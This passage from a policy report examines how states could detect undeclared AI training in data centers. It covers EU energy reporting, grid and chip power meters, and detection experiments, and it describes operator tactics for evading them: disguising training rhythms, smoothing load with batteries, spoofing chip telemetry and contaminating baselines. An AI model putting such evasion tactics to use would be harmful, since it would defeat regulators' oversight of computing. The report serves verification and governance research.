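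The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The largest size category includes every site above 10 megawatts, so it groups a 12-megawatt data center with a gigawatt campus.

From August 2027, each data center that has reported is due to get a public label, unless the European Parliament or the Council blocked the new rules during a two-month review. Under a March 2026 draft (European Commission, 2026), the label would show the site's name, type, operator and location. The label also grades the site's energy and water efficiency, but it will not show total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). Data centers that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt from reporting.

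The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A. A one-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site can both get an A, so the grade doesn't show how much computing a site can do.

### Many data centers did not report

About 770 data centers reported in the first round, or 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That round took place in 2024. In 2026, Jahangir's *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* still described compliance as uneven.

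Governments may be responsible for some of the missing reports. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes how Ireland struggled to set up a way to collate the information. A government spokesperson said the energy department was working with the industry and the Commission to improve the process.

Germany goes beyond reporting requirements by setting minimum performance standards for new data centers, and the Commission is considering similar standards for the whole EU. EU-wide standards would give regulators a stronger reason to check the energy figures, since an operator could break the law by missing a target as well as by failing to report. But efficiency standards would not limit which models a data center could train. Norway, which is outside the EU, comes closer to what an AI regulator needs because it asks operators for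 basic details of their workloads.

### The dispute over confidentiality

In *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the secrecy of site-level figures to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group. The Commission's December 2023 draft already provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope proposed identical wording that would make every site's figures commercially confidential, even if someone filed a freedom-of-information request. The Commission put the wording into the final regulation almost unchanged. In early 2025, a senior Commission official e-mailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures secret.

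Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) requested the figures in all 27 EU countries and described meeting a "wall of silence". Lighthouse Reports then filed a complaint with the convention's compliance committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the new labels hide how much each site actually strains the grid and water supplies.

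The companies' argument about commercial secrets is somewhat convincing for electricity, because a rival could use a site's IT power to estimate how much computing its owner had bought. It is much less convincing for water. Keeping the electricity figures secret also protects the companies less than it seems to, since Epoch AI has already published a close estimate of the power at Sines.

Host governments lose less from the clause than journalists and researchers do, because governments can see the figures for their own territory. But they lose the help of outsiders who might notice an error, such as an engineer who had worked at a site and could recognize that its reported power was far too low.

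### What grid companies and planning authorities know

A grid company knows how much power a data center may draw and how much it has drawn. It often learns about a project years before the chips arrive, as Statnett did when Nscale applied for a gigawatt of capacity in northern Norway. The host state could use grid records to find data centers that have not reported. It could list every customer with a connection above a megawatt, remove the factories and hospitals, and ask the remaining companies for their reports.

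The grid company's meter can also expose a false report. If an operator understates its electricity use, the figure will not match the grid company's bills, whereas a job missing from a developer's own logs contradicts no other company's records. The meter does not record power that the site generates itself, but the EU report should include it, because operators have to measure every source of supply.

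Planning files show the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and usually the backup generators. Operators normally install enough generators to keep the site running when the grid fails, so the generators' combined capacity gives another estimate of the site's load. That estimate will be too high if some generators are spares. The EU report helps account for spares because it includes the site's level of redundancy, meaning how much duplicate electrical equipment it has. The estimate will be too low if the developer bought fewer generators and accepted that a power cut would interrupt training.

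A permit or grid connection shows only what a site is allowed to use. Researchers who studied the Netherlands told Jahangir that some data centers run well below capacity. A host state that assumed every site used its full connection would overestimate the computing on its territory.

The Commission is preparing a voluntary model agreement between public authorities, data centers, grid companies and energy suppliers, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). The agreement should cover grid connections and energy performance, and a host state could add a clause that gives its AI regulator the meter readings. Governments may be reluctant to ask for more, because the EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

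### How much a 100-megawatt site could compute

Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The site can run about 71,000 accelerators. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the Malaysian example, together they perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 41 days, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four days.

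The result is different for newer chips. With a PUE of 1.15, about 87 of the 100 megawatts would reach the IT equipment. That would power about 669 GB300 racks, or 48,000 GPUs, at 130 kilowatts per rack, the figure for Sines. Epoch AI's estimate for Sines implies 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU at 8-bit precision. The GPUs are about half as fast at 16-bit precision, which developers also use for training.

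| Chips and speed | Accelerators | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | 71,000 | 4.1 days | 41 days |
| GB300, 16-bit, a third of peak speed | 48,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| GB300, 8-bit, a third of peak speed | 48,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| GB300, 8-bit, full peak speed | 48,000 | 12 hours | 5 days |

The site holds a third fewer accelerators in the GB300 rows, but it finishes sooner because each one is much faster. An official who knew only the site's power could misjudge a run's length by a factor of eight. The host could learn the chip model from import papers or by looking at the racks, which would remove part of this uncertainty. The rest depends on the developer's software and choice of precision, which an inspector cannot see from outside.

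The same arithmetic is more useful for ruling sites out. At a third of peak speed and 8-bit precision, a site needs about 3.4 megawatts of IT power to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Even at peak speed, it needs about 1.1 megawatts. A host worried about such runs could ignore its smallest data centers, unless a developer might spread one run across several of them.

The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is already slightly too high to cover every site capable of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A site just below the threshold could complete one in about eight months at a third of peak speed without having to report. As chips improve, smaller and smaller sites will be able to do the same.

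### What a year's total can hide

Suppose the 100-megawatt site reports that its IT equipment used 533 gigawatt-hours last year, or 70% of the maximum. The government could not tell from this figure whether the machines served a chatbot at a steady 70% of full power or trained models at full power for 255 days and were then switched off. In the second case, the site could have completed about 17 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each taking 14 days on GB300 chips at their 8-bit speed.

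A single training run would be even harder to find. Training for 14 days at full power uses about 30 gigawatt-hours, less than 6% of the reported total. The chatbot's electricity use could easily change by that much from one year to the next as it gained or lost users. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about a tenth as much electricity as the 14-day run.

The report would also arrive late. If the developer trained a model in January 2026, the electricity it used would appear in a report due on 15 May 2027, and by then the model might have been in use for a year.

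More frequent readings, which the grid company's meter normally takes, would help show when the site used electricity. Readings taken many times a second might also show what kind of work the chips were doing. But no meter reading can show which customer the work was for. If a Portuguese bank and a Chinese AI developer each rented half of the site, total electricity use would be the same as if the bank had rented all of it and done the same work.

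## Whether a power meter can detect AI training

A large training run makes a data center's electricity use rise and fall about once a second. A fast enough meter can record these swings, which do not show up in an annual energy report. In 2026 researchers published several experiments on using power readings to find training that an operator has not declared.

Inspectors would want power readings to show what kind of work the chips did and how much computation it involved. A host that bans undeclared training above 10²⁵ FLOP needs to know both, because smaller training runs would still be legal. In the experiments, power readings identified the kind of work well, though only in simulations and on small numbers of chips. They are much less useful for measuring the amount of computation.

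### Why training has a rhythm

A developer trains a large model by dividing the data among thousands of accelerator chips. Each chip processes its share and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all apply the same changes before starting the next batch. They draw close to full power while calculating and less while waiting for the exchange to finish. Because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, the chips stay synchronized, and the power draw of the whole site rises and falls with theirs.

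Inference has no such shared rhythm. A chatbot's servers take on new requests and drop finished ones at every step, so their power fluctuates irregularly. Power use in ordinary cloud computing is smoother still. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of equipment for evening out power swings, reports that a conventional cloud data center runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and that its total power changes over minutes or hours.

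Grid engineers study the training rhythm because repeated swings in demand can cause oscillations across a power grid. Ko and Zhu modelled this rhythm in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), using published measurements of chips and data centers. In their model, the training cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and power drops by about 30% during each exchange. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a wider range of 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, with swings of tens of megawatts at a single data center.

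Engineers disagree about the size and even the direction of the swing. *EasyRider* puts the drop at 80–95% for large clusters of modern chips. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power instead of a dip. Ko and Zhu could not test their model against a real site because companies keep those measurements private, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also mentions the lack of real-world data. But all these studies describe a swing that repeats regularly, and an inspector could look for that repetition without knowing the swing's exact shape.

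### Finding the rhythm from outside the building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) tested whether an inspector could detect the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power draw. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated the power draw. They took the training load from Ko and Zhu and wrote their own model of inference, which they did not check against measurements. At each simulated site, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) jobs shared the rest. The aim was to detect when the large job was training rather than running the inference the operator had declared.

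They could not look for a fixed frequency, because the cycle slows down or speeds up when chips overheat or network links clog. Instead, they borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes.

The method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the best path through the pieces, choosing one frequency in each:

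V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − Σ|change in frequency|]

Here N is the number of pieces. L measures how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in the same piece, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum subtracts one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency between consecutive pieces. Training scores high because its rhythm stands out in piece after piece and drifts slowly. Inference produces strong variation at one frequency in one piece and at a different frequency in the next, so a path must either include weaker frequencies or lose points for moving between strong ones.

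An inspector raises the alarm if V exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large training run would exceed it. They tested 200 training recordings at each of several amounts of drift. The method detected all the recordings with a steady rhythm and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady recordings but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

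Achieving these results requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged a full second of power, because the rise and fall within the second mostly cancelled out. Meters that filter out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

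Ordinary billing meters are far too slow to show individual training cycles, because they commonly record only the total energy a customer used in each quarter-hour or hour. At one cycle a second, a quarter-hour reading merges about 900 cycles into one number. The host would need a faster meter, but this could go on the same cable, and two readings a second would produce only 172,800 numbers a day. The grid company could install the meter on its own side of the connection, so neither the operator nor its home government would have to let anyone into the server hall.

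In the simulations, a meter at the grid connection still detected every undisguised training run when training made up only a fifth of the AI load. The Chinese developer in the Johor example used two-fifths of the site's chips, so its run should have been detectable by this standard, although the rest of Johor's load would have differed from the simulated load.

Fast meters at several sites might also reveal a training run that a developer has split between them. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* explains that when one training job runs across several campuses, the power draw at each follows the same cycle. A grid company that serves two of the campuses could compare the recordings, as long as the regulator had the right to use them.

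### When the operator tries to hide the run

The operator in the simulations could also know exactly how the detector worked. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. They then tried a variant of the most successful disguise, which hid training in 73% of recordings.

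That is a high rate for five minutes, but a large training run lasts days or months, so an inspector can combine evidence from many recordings. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs that used this disguise. They scored each five-minute recording for how unusual it was, kept a running product of the scores, and raised an alarm once it passed 1,000. This caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not catch them even if the inspector watched for longer.

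The disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though it did not slow down the chips. In a small training experiment, the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more with tuned training settings. With another disguise, it needed 267% more. If the 93% figure held for large models, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the 100-megawatt site described earlier would take about 27 days instead of 14. That delay would matter to a company competing to release a model first, but a developer with spare chips and a strong reason to hide might accept it.

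The figure is far from certain to hold. The researchers measured it on a model with 30 million weights, tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest models. They also tested only the disguises they thought of, so a developer might find a cheaper one.

An operator could also remove the rhythm without meaning to hide anything. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) lists energy storage and smoothing of the chips' power among the ways engineers have proposed to protect the grid from training loads. A large enough battery would make the meter reading at the grid connection nearly flat. If the host state's grid company required such a battery, the state's AI regulator could lose evidence. The regulator could ask for a second meter between the battery and the servers. If the storage is inside the racks, that meter has to go inside the building, and the host loses the advantage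 of measuring from outside.

### Three false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. A country with 20 large sites would have to deal with nearly 60 a day.

Hidden training is probably rare, which makes each alarm harder to interpret. If a site trained secretly on one day in every hundred without disguising it, a detector that caught 96% of training recordings would produce about 277 correct alarms and 285 false ones over the hundred days. An inspector who responded to a single alarm would find nothing about half the time. The correct alarms would all come on the same day and the false ones would mostly be scattered, so the inspector should wait for a cluster of alarms.

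The multiplied scores do this more systematically. Kimpson and colleagues designed the test to raise a false alarm on no more than 0.1% of honest sites, however long the inspector watched. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, it raised three false alarms. Even if the inspector restarted the test every morning, 20 honest sites would produce roughly one false alarm every 50 days, few enough for the host to investigate each one properly.

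But this calculation assumes that false alarms at a site are unrelated to one another, and some legitimate work could cause them repeatedly. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents may process them in equal batches, giving its power use a rhythm much like that of training. Servers that only read users' prompts can show a similar rhythm under steady demand, and so can some scientific programs. The hardware can also produce one. In the single Nvidia A100 that the researchers measured, the power controller caused a regular variation about once every two to three seconds.

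Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies their own equipment produces. A host could make a similar list for each data center, though it would need the operator's help to examine the equipment. The host could also collect recordings when it knew no training was taking place and set the threshold from those, which would be more reliable than setting it from a simulation.

If the host allows small training runs, a correct alarm may come from a permitted one. The alarm's length helps show how large the run could be. The 100-megawatt site needs about 12 hours for 10²⁵ operations even at peak speed, so a rhythm that lasted two hours could account for at most a sixth of them. A regulator could ignore it unless similar episodes kept recurring. A rhythm that lasted three weeks would justify asking the operator for its job logs.

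### A probe on one chip's power cable

Inspectors could get a much more detailed signal by measuring inside a server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at about ten million samples a second. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 openly available language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other activities, including sorting data and sitting idle.

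The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories, to distinguish training, inference and everything else. It was right 97% of the time on AI models that were not in its training data. A chip working alone doesn't exchange results with other chips, so the classifier had to rely on other signs. The clearest was a dip in current after each batch, while the chip updates the model's weights, a step that depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory. The classifier was still right about 95% of the time when the researchers reduced the recordings to 38,000 samples a second, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

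Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on three and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the hardest one. Adding a test for the dip in current raised that to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which the researchers measured it.

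### Checking the work the operator has declared

A classifier of this kind has to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a detector that needs no examples of disguised training, again with a probe on one H200. Inspectors first record the operator's declared work, and the detector then flags anything that looks different.

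Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran it or sat idle. The detector learned from recordings of three permitted activities: reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It examined the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows did not resemble those recordings. On the test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and half of the alarms came within three seconds of the start of an episode.

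The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half-hour the chip spent answering queries. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate for that work could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 34,000 a day across the 12,600 GPUs at Sines.

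An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared scientific computing set it off almost continuously. The detector would suit an agreement that required the operator to declare every kind of work in advance, but it would be a poor fit for a commercial cloud whose customers start new kinds of jobs every day. Kimpson did not test how much harder the recording becomes as the list of declared work grows.

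The detector's reliability depends on the original recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a fault inspectors would quickly notice. But when training contaminated the recording, the detector missed hidden training, while during declared work it raised no alarm, as a working detector would. Contaminating about 5% of the part of the recording that sets the alarm threshold was enough to hide one of the test runs completely.

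Inspectors therefore need to be sure that no training happens while they record. They should also record on several days, since a detector based on a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Afterwards they can run training themselves to check that the detector flags it. Kimpson found that ordinary training is too easy a test, because a contaminated detector could still catch it but miss training mixed with inference.

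### Readings from the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power, temperature, memory use and several other quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs. The runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to recent data-center chips, with up to eight GPUs working together. The readings do not include the model's weights, its training data or users' conversations.

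The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows without training. A day has 2,880 windows, so if the errors were spread evenly, each chip that did no training would set off nearly 90 false alarms a day. As with the site meter, an inspector would have to look for a sustained pattern, preferably on many chips at once.

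Rahman and Tajdari also played both hider and detector over five rounds and tried 20 families of disguises. In the last round, the hider could study the detector's inner workings. The detector's accuracy against new disguises from that round ranged from 43% to 87%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the detector was useless in the hardest case. But when training used several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6%, even when the hider tried to disguise the training. Large models need thousands of GPUs, so this result is more relevant to the runs a host would worry about, although nobody has tested the detector on a cluster of that size.

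The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so it could send the regulator false numbers, or numbers saved from a day of ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if the chip protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings and verifies the monitoring software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that such protections do not yet exist.

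The counters are more promising for a cloud company that wants to check on its own customers, because it can read them itself and an ordinary customer cannot alter them. A host state could require the company to run a classifier and report suspicious jobs, as Heim and his colleagues proposed. This would not work if customers rented whole servers and ran all the software on them, or if the cloud company itself wanted to hide the training.

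A host could partly check the counters against a meter it trusts. If the chips at Sines reported 12 megawatts in total while the building drew 25, cooling would not explain the difference. But if the operator substituted saved readings from an equally busy day of inference, the totals would match.

### Who may install the instrument

The closer an instrument is to the chips, the more companies have to cooperate.

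| Instrument | Who would have to allow it | What the operator could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Meter at the grid connection | The grid company | Batteries and generators behind the meter |
| Meter on a rack | The building's owner and the company that runs the servers | Storage inside the rack |
| Probe inside a server | The server's owner, and probably its tenants | The recording of declared work, and the probe itself if nobody guards it |
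| The chip's own counters | Whoever controls the server's software | The readings themselves |

At Sines, Portugal could probably arrange a grid meter through the grid company. To put a probe inside a rack, it would need Nscale to open its servers and Microsoft to accept a foreign government's device in servers that run its customers' work. Portugal could make this access a condition of the permit for the next building. But Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would also have to monitor the probes continuously on site, which police or inspectors could not do in a single visit with a warrant.

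Both probe studies used a version of the H200 that is a separate card with its own power cable. The racks at Sines contain a newer type of chip in a different arrangement, so inspectors would first have to find out where they could place a probe.

Developers would have a good reason to object. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers can use the same kind of physical signal to work out a model's structure, recover its weights or reconstruct users' text. A probe that collected millions of samples a second might give the host some of the information that confidential computing is meant to protect. The developer's home government might object too, for the same reason it would object to an order to hand over the weights.

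A probe that sampled less often would reveal less. The host could also process the signal in a sealed device that both sides had examined, and send only the alarms to the regulator. That would greatly reduce the amount of data sent. At the rate Kimpson used, one probe produces about 35 gigabytes of data a day, and 12,600 probes would produce about 435 terabytes.

### How much computation a power reading can rule out

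Even a perfect record of a site's energy use gives only a rough idea of how many operations the chips performed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could add to its declared work without making the total energy look suspicious. They assumed that the meter was perfect, that the operator had performed the declared work, and that the inspector had confirmed which number format the operator used.

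The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies. An A100 can multiply numbers in several formats, and in tests a 32-bit operation took about 13.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. The distance the data travelled within the chip changed it by only 4%. The chip's clock speed and voltage could not be controlled in the tests, but an estimate based on other work suggests that voltage could change the energy by another factor of 1.5.

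The measured operations each used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The same amount of energy could therefore run many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones. The inspector has to accept any energy total that honest work could explain, so a dishonest operator can fit extra operations within that total.

The researchers wrote the largest amount of hidden computation, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format, as

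β = min { [h(r₂ − r₁) + e] / r₃ , (1 − h)γ }

h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r₁ and r₂ of energy per operation, and r₃ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. e covers uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for anything else, such as staying switched on. γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's. The first expression in the braces is the limit from the energy reading, and the second is the limit from time, because hidden work has to fit into the part of the day the declared work leaves free.

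The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the declared work comes to 131 trillion. At between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, it uses between 144 and 287 joules each second, a gap of 143 joules. Uncertainty about the chip's other energy use adds 41 joules, leaving 184 joules a second that an inspector cannot account for. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, that is enough energy for about 361 trillion operations, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The hidden work can exceed that capacity because it uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast, so it fits into the remaining 58% of the chip's time.

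This is an upper limit that perhaps no single program can reach. It assumes that the operator gets the lowest possible energy use for everything at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy in the calculation only multiply zeros, which is useless for training. In a working example with the declared work at about a fifth of capacity, a chip ran hidden computation equal to 41% of its capacity and used no more energy than in an honest run. The worst-case figure therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

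The limit falls if the inspector knows more. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 A100s would need to perform 10²⁵ hidden operations under each limit. This calculation multiplies the result for one chip by 10,000, but the researchers do not claim that the result scales this way.

| What the inspector knows or can assume | Limit on hidden computation, as a share of declared capacity | Time for 10²⁵ hidden operations |
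|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on the inspector's own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model calculations in the study | 0.071 | 17 months |
| Also that the chip was busy throughout, so it was never in its lowest-power state | 0.059 | 21 months |

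A power reading would be quite useful in the strictest case, but a host would find the conditions for that case hard to meet. To repeat the declared work, the regulator would need its own accelerators and the developer's programs and data. It would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which the researchers say nobody has a usable way to observe independently. Without the clock speed, repeating the work barely helps, and the limit stays at about 1.

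A host could reasonably make the more modest assumption that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, since developers who train large models are likely to use them. Under that assumption, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without any extra access, and the 10,000 chips would need at least 56 days. The assumption is weaker for newer chips, because some developers now train in 8-bit formats.

All these figures come from the built-in energy counter of one chip model, introduced in 2020. A meter at the grid connection would also record cooling and electrical losses, increasing the uncertainty. The researchers leave open how to calculate the limit for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to spread declared work among thousands of chips.

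### Training that does not keep time

The site-meter method detects training only if the chips work in step, at a speed within the range the inspector searches. Developers train most large models this way today, but they could use methods in which the chips do not wait for one another. Kimpson and colleagues did not test those methods.

The signals from training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work become more alike, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper adds that developers can increasingly improve a model's abilities by giving it more computation while it answers. If so, a rule that covers only training would miss some of the computation a host cares about, even if every meter worked perfectly.

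The most important missing evidence is a recording from a real site. A single A100 is a poor substitute because its power varies by only about 0.4% during each training cycle, and the much larger swings come from many chips waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record several GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. A host state could help without a foreign operator's permission by putting a fast meter on a public supercomputer, asking researchers to train a model there at known times, and checking whether the training rhythm is still detectable at the grid connection.

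## Seizing a foreign-run business: the Dutch Nexperia case and remote cut-offs

If a host state concluded from a power meter or a job log that an operator was breaking its rules, the state could try to shut the site or take it over. The Netherlands went some way towards a takeover in September 2025, when it intervened at Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, for cars and consumer electronics, and does not run data centers. But like many AI operators, it has buildings, staff and computer systems in several countries, and the dispute tested which of them a government could control.

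### What the Dutch order allowed

Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. The Dutch economics ministry received information that he was moving production, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cites people close to the situation who said he planned to ship machines out of Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China.

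On 30 September, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used the Act since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025).

Karremans told parliament in a letter, Tweede Kamer's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), that the order let him review Nexperia's decisions and block any that might harm its production capacity, knowledge or continuity. He could not run the company himself, and its normal production and exports had to continue. Karremans said news reports were wrong to describe the order as seizing control of Nexperia.

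The order also covered factories abroad, because the Dutch head office controls the subsidiaries there. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans told parliament that the cooperation of Nexperia's board was therefore very important, but he could hardly count on it while Zhang led the company.

Some of Nexperia's own directors helped solve this problem. On 1 October they asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The case was legally separate from the minister's order, but the Dutch state joined it to support the directors, partly because Zhang's suspension would make the board more likely to cooperate.

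In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in place. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, the court found signs that the company had changed strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting internally, and had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry.

### The Chinese factory breaks away

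Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, packaged them and tested them. On 4 October 2025, China began to require licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda had to stop making some of its cars. Karremans had designed his order to avoid interrupting exports, but he could not control China's response.

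Two weeks later, the Chinese subsidiary told its staff to reject any instructions from abroad, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the head office accused the subsidiary of misappropriating the company seals, opening its own bank accounts, telling customers to pay into them and refusing to pay for wafers. Dutch law let the court suspend the chief executive but gave the head office in Nijmegen no practical way to make workers in China obey.

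Karremans suspended his order on 19 November as a goodwill gesture, after China began approving exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites, and the court's measures remained in place.

The head office still controlled the wafers and much of the computer system. It stopped supplying wafers directly to the Chinese factory in late 2025, though it offered to sell them to customers. On the evening of 3 March 2026 it disabled the accounts of all its employees in China. Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) reports that this blocked access to Office 365 and to SAP, software for managing orders and production.

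The two sides disagree about the damage. The Chinese subsidiary reported significant disruption but told customers three days later that most operations had resumed, according to Reuters. The head office said it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the subsidiary had fixed any side effects within hours. It also accused the Chinese managers of having already moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production to a separate network, according to Roos (2026) in *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production*. If so, the factory may have recovered quickly because its managers had prepared to work without the head office.

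The wafers took much longer to replace. In August 2026 the subsidiary's chief executive, John Chang, claimed that it made nearly all its chips from local supplies and had shipped more than 40 billion in eleven months, according to 任's *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026), written for a Chinese state website. Before the split, the whole group had shipped more than 110 billion products a year. By November the subsidiary said its local supply chain ran from design to manufacturing, but it was still moving existing products to the new process, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

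### Two halves of a company in late 2026

Officials appointed by the Dutch court say Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries are in effect separate and under Wingtech's control. The Dutch-run part is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and its revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026).

On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials to look for outside investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech must also withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit, and that fines for violating the ruling can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia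 dispute* (2026).

Chinese courts also have power over the company. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets and the Dutch company's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech in Amsterdam for building a rival supply chain.

Karremans argues that without his order, Europe would have lost Nexperia's production and knowledge entirely. Nobody can test that claim, but the European factories are still operating and Zhang no longer runs them. The Netherlands preserved the part of the business that its courts and European partners could reach, but did not gain control of the part in China.

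### What carries over to a data center

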